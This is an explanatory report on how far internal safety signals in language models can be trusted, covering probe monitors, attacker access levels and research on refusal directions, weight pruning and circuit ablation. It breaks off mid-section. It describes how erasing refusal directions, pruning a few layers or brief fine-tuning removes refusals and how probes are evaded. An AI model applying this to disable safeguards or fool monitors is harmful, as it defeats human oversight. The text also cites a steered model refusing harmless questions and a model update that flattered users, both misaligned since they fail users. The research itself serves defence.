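# How Far Internal Safety Signals in AI Models Can Be Trusted When Attackers Can See or Suppress Them

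## What is an internal safety signal, and what can an attacker see or change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers can now trace part of this behaviour in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Some patterns in the activations accompany harmful requests, and some lead to a refusal. An internal safety signal is any activation or component that serves to detect or prevent harmful behaviour.

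How useful such a signal is depends on the attacker's access to the model. Some attackers can reach a model only through a company's service, while others can download the weights and change them. Does the signal still protect anyone when the attacker can inspect or alter the model? If not, which other safeguards are needed? And what should a developer or a government conclude before publishing weights, which can't be recalled afterwards?

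### From text to activations

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Beam, a model from Reflection AI, each vector has 5,120 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main components. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text: it gives every earlier token a weight and adds up a mixture accordingly, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a river mentioned a sentence before. The second, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Barez, Wu and colleagues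 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for one layer, which in words is:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's output + MLP's output

The MLP's input is the sum of the first two terms. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because every layer follows this rule, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) links the name to the way each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

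*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that, because of these additions, the output of any component can influence any later one, not just the next. If an early layer adds something that marks a request as an attempt to write malware, that mark can still be present many layers later. An outside program that copies out the model's internal numbers can also detect the mark.

After the final layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by combining the last vector with a fixed list of numbers for that token. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Mechanically, a refusal happens when the opening words of a refusal receive high scores.

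### Directions and projections

Activations carry a lot of information, but the raw numbers are hard for people to interpret (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Looking at one number at a time helps little, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions. A vector of 5,120 numbers is an arrow in a space with 5,120 axes, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The further the arrow extends along the line, the more strongly the property is present.

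The dot product measures this by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. When the direction vector has length one, the dot product equals the projection, which is the length of the arrow's shadow on the line, with a minus sign if the arrow points the other way.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token and refusal varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation (3, 1) has projection 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so refusal is strongly present. The activation (1, −2) has projection 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The activation (4, −3) is the longest of the three, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it is at right angles to the refusal direction. A detector that measured only this projection would still read zero if that activation were made longer in the same direction.

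The same geometry can be used to change an activation as well as read it. Adding twice the refusal direction to (4, −3) gives (5.2, −1.4), and the projection rises from 0 to 2. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, such an addition also changes what the model does, and the projection approximately measures how strongly the property is present.

This is only a useful approximation. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, that some concepts lie along directions, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all of them do. Some properties depend on several groups of directions that interact, and refusal may be one of them, so a researcher who finds a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing has not shown that it is the whole refusal mechanism. A projection onto one direction is also likely to pick up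 traces of others, because a space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at exact right angles, and models probably represent far more properties than that.

### Gauges and gates

Internal safety signals can do two different jobs. A signal can provide a reading, like a boiler's pressure gauge, which prevents harm only if someone checks it. It can also be part of the mechanism that makes the model behave safely, like a valve that opens under pressure without anyone watching.

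A gauge here is an activation pattern that an outside detector reads. The detector is usually a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a score. Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, to find where a model holds particular information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers turned them into active monitors.

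*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam. The probe has about 350,000 trainable numbers, less than a millionth the size of the model it monitors. It reads the 5,120 activations at one intermediate layer token by token, keeps a running memory of the conversation, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The team set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger it. On fresh test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and raised a false alarm in 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of the same passages, caught 72.7%.

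None of this changes Beam. The score provides protection only if an operator connects it to some action. In the team's speed tests, the serving software held back each token until its score arrived, at which point an operator could stop the reply. With the probe on its own graphics processor, throughput fell by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes add virtually no computation, since the model has already done most of it.

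A gate is part of the model's own computation. The main example is the refusal mechanism, whose output later layers use to produce a refusal. Safety training shapes this mechanism in the weights, so it runs wherever the weights run, with or without an operator.

Gauges and gates require different evidence. To show that something is a gauge, researchers only need to show that the activations predict the property, and a probe may well pick up information that plays no part in producing the model's reply. To show that something is a gate, they have to change the activation and check whether the behaviour changes with it. One direction can pass both tests. For example, the refusal direction is a gate, and a probe that measured it would be a gauge.

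Gauges and gates also fail differently. A gauge fails when someone disconnects it or when its score stays low during harmful activity. A gate fails when a harmful request no longer leads to a refusal, although the activations may still mark the request as harmful. If they do, a gauge could keep working after the gate fails, provided the operator still controls the gauge.

### Four rungs of access

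What an attacker can do to either kind of signal depends on access, and it helps to picture the possibilities as a ladder.

On the lowest rung the attacker sends queries and gets text back. Activations and scores stay out of sight.

At the next level of access, the attacker also sees a detector's verdicts. Operators have little reason to publish scores, but a service that breaks off a reply or shows a policy notice in effect reveals that its detector fired, and an attacker can learn from that. Test results therefore need to be read with the attacker's access in mind. In a further experiment, Alfano and colleagues took attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam, 8.27% of which had succeeded, and replayed the successful ones to see which the probe would have flagged by the end of the reply. Only 0.56% of all attempts both succeeded and escaped the probe. The number of harmful tasks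 with at least one such escape fell from 77 to 16, out of 88. These are good results, but they apply to the lowest level of access, because the attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and received no feedback from it. The paper describes the test as a measure of how many recorded attacks the probe intercepts, not of how well it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

On the third rung, the attacker can read the activations of the same model or a similar one. Reflection AI made this possible for Beam when it released the model's weights on 16 October 2026, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Anyone with enough hardware can now compute the activations that a probe on a hosted copy takes as input, even without the probe. An attacker could use the downloaded model directly for the harmful task, but Beam has 501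 billion parameters, and Alfano and colleagues ran it on four data-centre processors. An attacker might therefore study a copy on rented hardware for a day and still depend on someone else's service in the long run. Companies also host private variants of public models, and the public original gives an outsider a rough guide to the private one.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers an idealised case in which two models have final-layer activations of the same length and give the same scores to every possible next token on every input. It proves that, under standard technical conditions, an invertible affine map connects the two models' final-layer activations. Such a map can rotate, stretch and shift the space, but it keeps straight lines straight, so a property that varies along a direction in one model varies along a corresponding direction in the other. In their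 experiments, Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from one small model, Qwen-7B, to another, Mistral-7B, without any labelled examples for the second. They present this as a help to people who build monitors, but it also suggests that keeping a hosted model's activations secret protects less than one might expect when a close relative is public.

It is hard to say how much less. The theorem covers the final layer of models that agree exactly, with a weaker version for models that nearly agree, but the Beam probe reads an intermediate layer. Barez and colleagues also report that the evidence for independently trained models arriving at the same internal representations is fragile.

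At the highest level of access, full white-box access, the attacker holds the weights and can change them. The attacker can run the model without the gauge. The gate remains, but it consists of weights, which the attacker can alter directly or by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Defenders can instead hope for tamper resistance, which means making harmful changes so laborious that fewer people complete them.

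The common ways of deploying a model put attackers in these positions:

| Deployment | What the attacker can do | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: the operator keeps the weights | Send queries, and see blocks if the service shows them | First or second; third if the same or a similar model is public |
| Hosted fine-tuning: customers supply training data for a copy that the operator runs | Change the weights without being able to read or copy them | Between the lower rungs and the top |
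| Stolen weights | Read, run and change everything | Top, for the thief and anyone the thief supplies |
| Open weights | Read, run and change everything | Top, for everyone |

Hosted fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly on the ladder, because the customer can change the weights, as an attacker on the top rung can, but sees almost none of what such an attacker normally sees. Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of tampering used these services. The gate is therefore exposed to the customer. The operator still controls the gauge, but has to use it on a model that has changed since the probe was trained.

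A model can also move between rows within days. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July (UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its licence permits modification and distribution (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Any test of the hosted service in those eleven days therefore covered attackers who would have much more access once the weights were published.

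Releasing a model's weights cannot be reliably undone. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to recall the existing copies.

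### Assurance belongs to a rung

Assurance is justified confidence that a safeguard holds against a stated kind of attacker. The claim "the model refuses harmful requests" gives no assurance because it does not specify who is asking or what else they can do. A test can support or refute a more specific claim, such as "attackers who can only send queries, and who make a thousand attempts each, obtain harmful help in fewer than one attempt in a hundred."

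Other industries set out such claims in safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes these as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". It proposes to work towards them for OpenAI's training runs, but concedes that AI models will be harder to treat rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

A strong result on one rung should not be treated as even partial evidence about the next, because the attacker's task changes. An attacker who can only send queries has to find a text that evades the signal and still draws out useful help, and a test on that rung estimates how often this happens. An attacker who holds the weights does not need such a text. A million more queries would make the first estimate more precise but would not show how many weights the second attacker has to change. The probe's 93.1% has no counterpart on the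 top rung because no probe is running there.

Results from tests against a stronger attacker apply to a weaker one more reliably than the reverse. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with a chat window can do, so a safeguard that withstood the first should withstand the second, as long as the testers also tried the simpler attacks.

Casper and colleagues write that the measures leading developers of closed models rely on (training interventions, content classifiers and usage policies) give no reliable assurances for open-weight models. This judgement applies to the highest level of access, where attackers have the weights. The same classifier, with the same error rates, may be good evidence for a service whose operator keeps the weights private and leaves the classifier on.

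## How concentrated is the refusal mechanism inside current models?

An attacker who has a model's weights can change any of them, and refusal is easier to remove without ruining the model when it depends on fewer weights. In the open models that researchers have examined, refusal depends on a limited part of the network. Researchers still disagree about what that part looks like and whether other parts can take over if it is removed.

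### One direction in thirteen models

Much of the current work goes back to a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights).

The team ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations. At a given layer and position in the text, they took the average over each group and subtracted:

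refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

Topic and wording vary within both groups, so averaging largely cancels them out and leaves mainly what separates the groups. If harmful instructions average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1) in the toy model with two numbers per token, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the toy refusal direction used earlier. In a real model the calculation gives one candidate for every layer and position, and the team kept the one that best controlled refusal on further instructions while disturbing other behaviour least.

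Arditi and colleagues intervened in two ways to test whether the direction controls refusal or only correlates with it. First, they erased the direction from the activations by setting the projection onto it to zero and leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. The toy activation (3, 1), with projection 2.6, becomes (1.44, −1.08), with projection 0. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions without this intervention, but with it they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Second, the team added the direction while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

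Arditi and colleagues present the result as an existence proof. They warn that their method for choosing the direction relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best one, and that larger or proprietary models may differ. Beam is about seven times the size of the largest model they tested. They named the direction after its effect but leave open what it represents, which could be "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name.

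### From a line to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to look for other directions that control refusal. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step towards three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and erasing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

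The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones, or better, and had fewer side effects. Erasing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing the optimised direction lowered the score only to 56.7, so the averaged direction had evidently picked up something besides refusal.

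The team then searched for whole regions in which every direction would work. Take several directions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ at right angles to one another and combine them:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

With two such directions, the combinations fill a quarter of a plane, and with three they fill a region like the corner of a room. Mathematicians call this shape a cone. The combinations exclude negative values because those would push the model away from refusing. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal. They checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. The higher-dimensional cones worked better in larger Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120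 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

The cones show that describing refusal as a single direction was too simple, but refusal is still concentrated in a small part of the space. Five dimensions out of 5,120 is about 0.1%.

Perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other, so finding several does not show that a model has several separate mechanisms. Erasing one direction leaves the projection onto any perpendicular direction unchanged within that layer, but later layers compute new activations from the altered ones using nonlinear operations. In the team's experiments, erasing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

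They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the other equally visible at every layer examined. Several refusal directions came close to this standard. Erasing any one of them made the model answer harmful requests clearly more often than erasing a random direction did, although each further direction the search found had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together worked better, and erasing four or more beat erasing the averaged direction. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one source. One reason for caution is that the search trained every direction towards the same target responses, which the team had produced using the averaged direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

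### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger. A request may lack necessary details, require something the model cannot do, or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

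Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of refusal directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees), and several were close to perpendicular. Refusals on safety or policy grounds clustered together, separately from refusals where the model lacked the necessary information or abilities.

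Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. The test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Depending on the direction added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy stayed near 50%. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. The one for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

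This agreement is partly due to the strength of the intervention, since any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At weaker settings, the four directions that were not about safety, out of five from one dataset, took effect somewhat more gradually. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was also an exception at full strength, leaving refusals about as frequent as before.

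The directions differed more clearly when they were erased. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, erasing a direction from one category usually turned few refusals into answers. The share was at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama 3, but ranged from 1% to 74% in Qwen. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories turned 81% of refusals into answers in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also report that erasing the main safety direction nearly abolished refusals on several safety datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the pooled set (2% in Gemma). Both results indicate that a direction drawn from one kind of prompt misses part of what the different kinds have in common.

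Joad and colleagues looked for that common part with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features appeared across all eleven categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. A sum of the top refusal features closely matched the original directions, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. These results suggest that the eleven directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. The researchers make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more.

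### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues also left open what the direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction and tested both by adding them to activations. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce an immediate refusal without changing whether the model classed the instruction as harmful. They also found cases in which a model internally classed a request as harmless but refused it.

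According to Zhao and colleagues, people often assume that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, and use it to predict harm. Such a detector would really measure whether the model is about to refuse, so it would miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A detector that reads harmfulness itself has a better chance of catching them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of safety across 18 languages, found that simple probes could often still read harmfulness from the activations when the model did not refuse. Researchers have already tried to close the separation between harmfulness and refusal, for example with *HARC* (2026), a training method that couples the two directions.

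Refusal and harm recognition are not fully separable in practice, because disabling refusal can also distort what a model reports about harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled refusal in two different ways and then asked the models whether requests were harmful. Qwen2.5-14B labelled 99% of harmful requests as harmful before the change, but only 18% after one method and 63% after the other. Llama 3.1 8B still recognised the harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it labelled as harmful rose from 2% to 63% or 39%, depending on the method. These results cover only the models' verbal answers, and a probe might still have read the right verdict from the activations.

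### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Many weights contribute to a single direction. Orgad and colleagues worked directly on the weights. They mainly targeted the model's ability to write harmful answers, which refusal holds back. They compare their approach to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers disable a small part of the brain and see which abilities suffer and which survive.

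To choose the part, they scored every weight. Take a harmful request together with a harmful response, and define the loss as

L = −log p(response | request)

The loss is low when the model finds the response likely. For a weight W, the gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. The importance score is the product of the two:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I(W) if it is treated as linear over that range. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by roughly 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely. A negative score therefore means that the weight supports the harmful response, and a positive score means that it works against it. If the team had dropped the sign, two weights with opposite effects of the same size would have looked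 equally important.

Many weights that support harmful answers support everything else the model writes as well. To spare those, the team computed a second score on ordinary tasks, this time ignoring the sign, since any weight with a large effect there is worth keeping. They then subtracted one set from the other:

weights to prune = top-scoring weights for harmful responses − top-scoring weights for ordinary tasks

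Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Pruning so few weights had a large effect in all three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier rated responses from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (full and specific harmful help). In the most demanding condition, the team also disabled refusal so that more refusals could not explain a lower rating. Harmfulness on the team's validation requests fell by 82% to 95%, while scores on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. The models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

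The effect was smaller on a separate set of requests. Llama's rating in the same condition fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen still scored 0.46. Across five other kinds of attack, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. The pruned weights clearly matter for producing harmful answers, but the models retained some ability to do so without them.

Two controls suggest that the effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning the same number of random weights, of similar size and in the same parts of the network, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less. Removing factual knowledge with the same method also damaged other abilities, so the method does not isolate every ability.

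### Shared between kinds of harm

The pruned weights also contributed to several kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using requests of one type, such as writing malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both types so that overlap in the examples could not explain the result. Harmfulness fell substantially for almost every pair of types. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped with each other, but shared almost nothing with weights selected for trivia.

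Pruning affected responses on some closely related harmless topics. Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice after pruning, up from 2%. The Qwen models mostly still answered but often apologised first.

The separation between harmful and ordinary writing seems to come largely from safety training. OLMo 3's developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, which makes it possible to compare the stages. With refusal disabled and a loss of up to ten points on trivia allowed, pruning cut harmfulness by 38.5% in the version trained only on example responses and by 94.1% in the next version, which had also learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Orgad and colleagues caution that only a controlled experiment could show whether this added stage or something else about the longer training caused the difference. Separation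 also grew with size among Qwen2.5 models. Pruning could not cleanly remove harmful answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but it could from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

### A gate in a few layers

Orgad and colleagues reasoned that if refusal works as a gate, changing a narrow band of layers should be enough to disable it. They decided in advance to count a mechanism as localised if changing weights in a block of adjacent layers, at most a quarter of the total, gave a harmfulness rating within 0.05 of the rating from changing the selected weights throughout the model.

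| Model | Layers | Smallest band that disables refusal | Smallest band that impairs harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 layers (16%) | 16 layers (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 layers (12%) | None up to half the model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 layers (11%) | None up to half the model |

In all three models, refusal passed and harmful writing failed. In Llama, half of the layers were enough to reproduce the full effect, but no eight-layer window the team tried within that half brought the rating below 0.61, close to the unpruned 0.67. In the Qwen models, the team found no band of up to half the layers that reproduced the full effect.

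"Concentrated" can mean confined to few weights or to few layers. Harmful writing depends on very few weights, but they are spread across the network's layers. Refusal can be disabled within a short stretch of layers, but the method that does this changes many more weights. Orgad and colleagues tried two pruning methods on refusal, one of which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. In Llama, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%, and pruning either one disabled most refusals.

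### What thirty examples restored

Pruning had not deleted the models' knowledge. Once the team got past the pruned models' increased tendency to refuse, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, although the explanations were somewhat worse. Orgad and colleagues describe a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing to give them. The term comes from neuropsychology and means that damage to one part impairs the first ability but spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse.

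The team then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, and much of the ability to write harmful answers came back. Thirty examples cannot teach a model all the knowledge it needs to answer unrelated harmful requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning and the fine-tuning must have rebuilt a route from it to the output.

The recovery was incomplete, and the standard classifier understated the gap. It rated many recovered answers highly because they had the right format and vocabulary, even when they lacked substance. A second language model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale of 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models that had never been pruned had a median score of 9, while the pruned ones received many more scores between 1 and 4. The test used only these 30 examples, so it is unclear whether longer fine-tuning would close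 the remaining gap. Orgad and colleagues say that their results offer insight rather than a defence ready for use.

### Removing parts of the refusal circuit

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tried to trace the path from recognising harm to refusing. They looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention component, and at individual neurons, the entries in an MLP's expanded list of numbers. To find what they call harmful detection heads, they compared pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a single word, and picked the heads whose attention moved most strongly to that word. They then picked the heads and neurons whose output pointed most strongly along the refusal direction, which they call refusal heads and safety neurons.

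If the groups form a chain, changing the detection heads' output should change what the refusal heads do. Chu and colleagues swapped that output between the harmful and harmless versions of each prompt and kept all other inputs to the chain fixed. In five of six models, giving the harmless prompt the harmful version's output closed 39% to 71% of the gap in the refusal heads' activity, and the reverse swap closed 20% to 35%. In Llama 3, the two swaps closed only 18% and 0.7%. The team suggests that Llama 3's path from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

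In a further test they zeroed the highest-ranked 1%, 3% and 5% of the circuit's components and measured how often the models still gave safe responses to harmful requests. The requests came with adversarial text designed to defeat refusal, which is why even the intact models score well below 100%:

| Model | Intact | 1% removed | 3% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
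| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Guanaco 7B | 3% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55% | 19% | 12% | 9% |

Chu and colleagues describe the drop as catastrophic across all the models, but that description fits some models better than others. Llama 2's rate declined gradually and was still more than half its original value after the team removed 3% of the components. Guanaco's rate was only 3% to begin with, so it could hardly fall, and its rise to 9% may be chance, since repeated runs of the team's evaluation varied by up to about five points. Llama 3 is the strangest case because the swap experiment suggested that its path was the most diffuse of the six, yet its rate fell almost completely at the first step. This is possibly because the removal test hit all three groups, including the refusal heads themselves, so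 a diffuse connection earlier in the path gave no protection.

The table has no column for randomly chosen components. The closest control is a separate experiment in which removing random heads or neurons barely changed the refusal heads' activity, while removing the identified ones reduced it sharply. The test also covers only requests with adversarial text attached, so we can infer little from it about how these models would treat a plainly worded harmful request after the same damage.

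Amplifying the identified components of the circuit had the opposite effect. The average rate of safe responses under this type of attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7% on average. This could help an operator who keeps the weights private, but someone who downloads them can scale the same components back down.

### Necessary parts and missing backups

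Most of these experiments remove part of a model and find that a behaviour fails. That is evidence that the part is necessary for the behaviour. It would be a much stronger claim to say that the part is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour on its own. Orgad and colleagues tested this for their pruned weights by keeping only those and setting all the others to zero, and the model collapsed. The full mechanism for harmful answers therefore has to include the general machinery for writing language.

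Arditi and colleagues call their direction sufficient for refusal because adding it made models refuse harmless requests. They mean it is sufficient within an otherwise complete model, whose later layers turn the direction into words. The direction also has to be present, which it may not be if earlier layers fail to detect that a request is harmful.

An attacker who holds the weights has the advantage because they need to disable only one necessary part of the refusal mechanism. Even if a defender could make that part impossible to change, refusal would still depend on every step before and after it.

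Having more refusal directions does not necessarily help the defender either. Suppose three directions each contribute 2 to a running total, and the model refuses when the total is at least 5. The total is normally 6, so the model refuses, but an attacker can bring it down to 4 and get an answer by removing any one of the three. If the threshold were 1.5 instead, any single direction would be enough for a refusal, and the attacker would have to remove all three. Both models have three directions, so telling them apart requires removing directions and checking whether the model still refuses.

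The cones of Wollschläger and colleagues look more like the first case. A direction qualified for a cone partly because erasing it alone made the model answer harmful requests. If the remaining directions had been effective backups, the model would have kept refusing. But the search would tend to miss a true backup, since erasing it alone would change nothing, so backups may still exist. Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. In the models tested so far, any backups that existed often failed to keep the model refusing.

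Shared causes further weaken the case for counting directions. Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in 100,000 if their failures were independent. But if all five depend on the same harm-recognition step, and that step misses one request in ten, they all fail at least one time in ten. Joad and colleagues found a shared core of features, and perpendicular directions weakened one another in later layers. Both results make some common dependence likely.

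The nearly independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are the best candidates for separate safeguards, because the model still refused some requests after researchers erased one of them. An attacker who can only send queries would need a prompt that suppresses all of them at once, which may be harder than suppressing one, but anyone with the weights can remove them together, as the researchers did.

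## What is left of a model's safety when refusal is suppressed?

An attacker who suppresses a model's refusals still needs useful answers from it. A model that answered every question about malware with nonsense would be no more dangerous than one that refused. How safe the model remains therefore depends on what else the suppression changes.

One argument is that very little safety remains. The abilities that make a model useful, such as writing programs or reasoning about chemistry, also serve harmful tasks. Safety training then adds a mechanism for refusing those tasks. If someone can suppress that mechanism and leave the abilities nearly intact, the model will be both willing and able to help with harmful tasks.

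Most of the doubt is about whether a model's refusal can be separated from its ability. If both depended on the same parts of the network, an attacker who removed refusal would also damage ability. Pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues are evidence against this, since refusal and harmful writing could fail independently, but they covered only three models.

### A toy model with three numbers

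Suppose a model's internal state consists of three numbers. The first is a refusal score, and the product of the other two is the correct answer to the task. The model refuses if the refusal score is above 1 and otherwise outputs the product. A harmful request produces the state (3, 2, 4), so the model refuses, even though the last two numbers already determine the answer, 8. Setting the refusal score to zero changes the state to (0, 2, 4), and the model outputs 8.

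Now suppose the refusal score is instead the projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which also draws on one of the task numbers. The same request scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the model again refuses. Erasing that direction subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the damage spreads to the task:

| Toy model | State | Refusal score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, intact | (3, 2, 4) | 3 | Refusal |
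| Separable, refusal erased | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 8 (correct) |
| Tangled, intact | (3, 2, 4) | 3.4 | Refusal |
| Tangled, refusal erased | (0.96, −0.72, 4) | 0 | −2.88 (wrong) |

The tangled model looks safer, but only against this way of suppressing refusal. If the attacker lowered the first number to −2 and left the others alone, the refusal score would be 0.4 and the answer would again be 8. A model that is damaged by one kind of tampering may therefore still work after another.

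Real models have no labelled numbers, so researchers measure ability before and after suppressing refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports such a check on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The other five models changed by less than one percentage point, and four of them improved. By this measure, the models resemble the separable toy. However, answering general-knowledge questions is very different from carrying out a harmful task, and the check does not measure the quality of answers the models would previously have refused to give.

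### Nine kinds of tampering, 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and ability together in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

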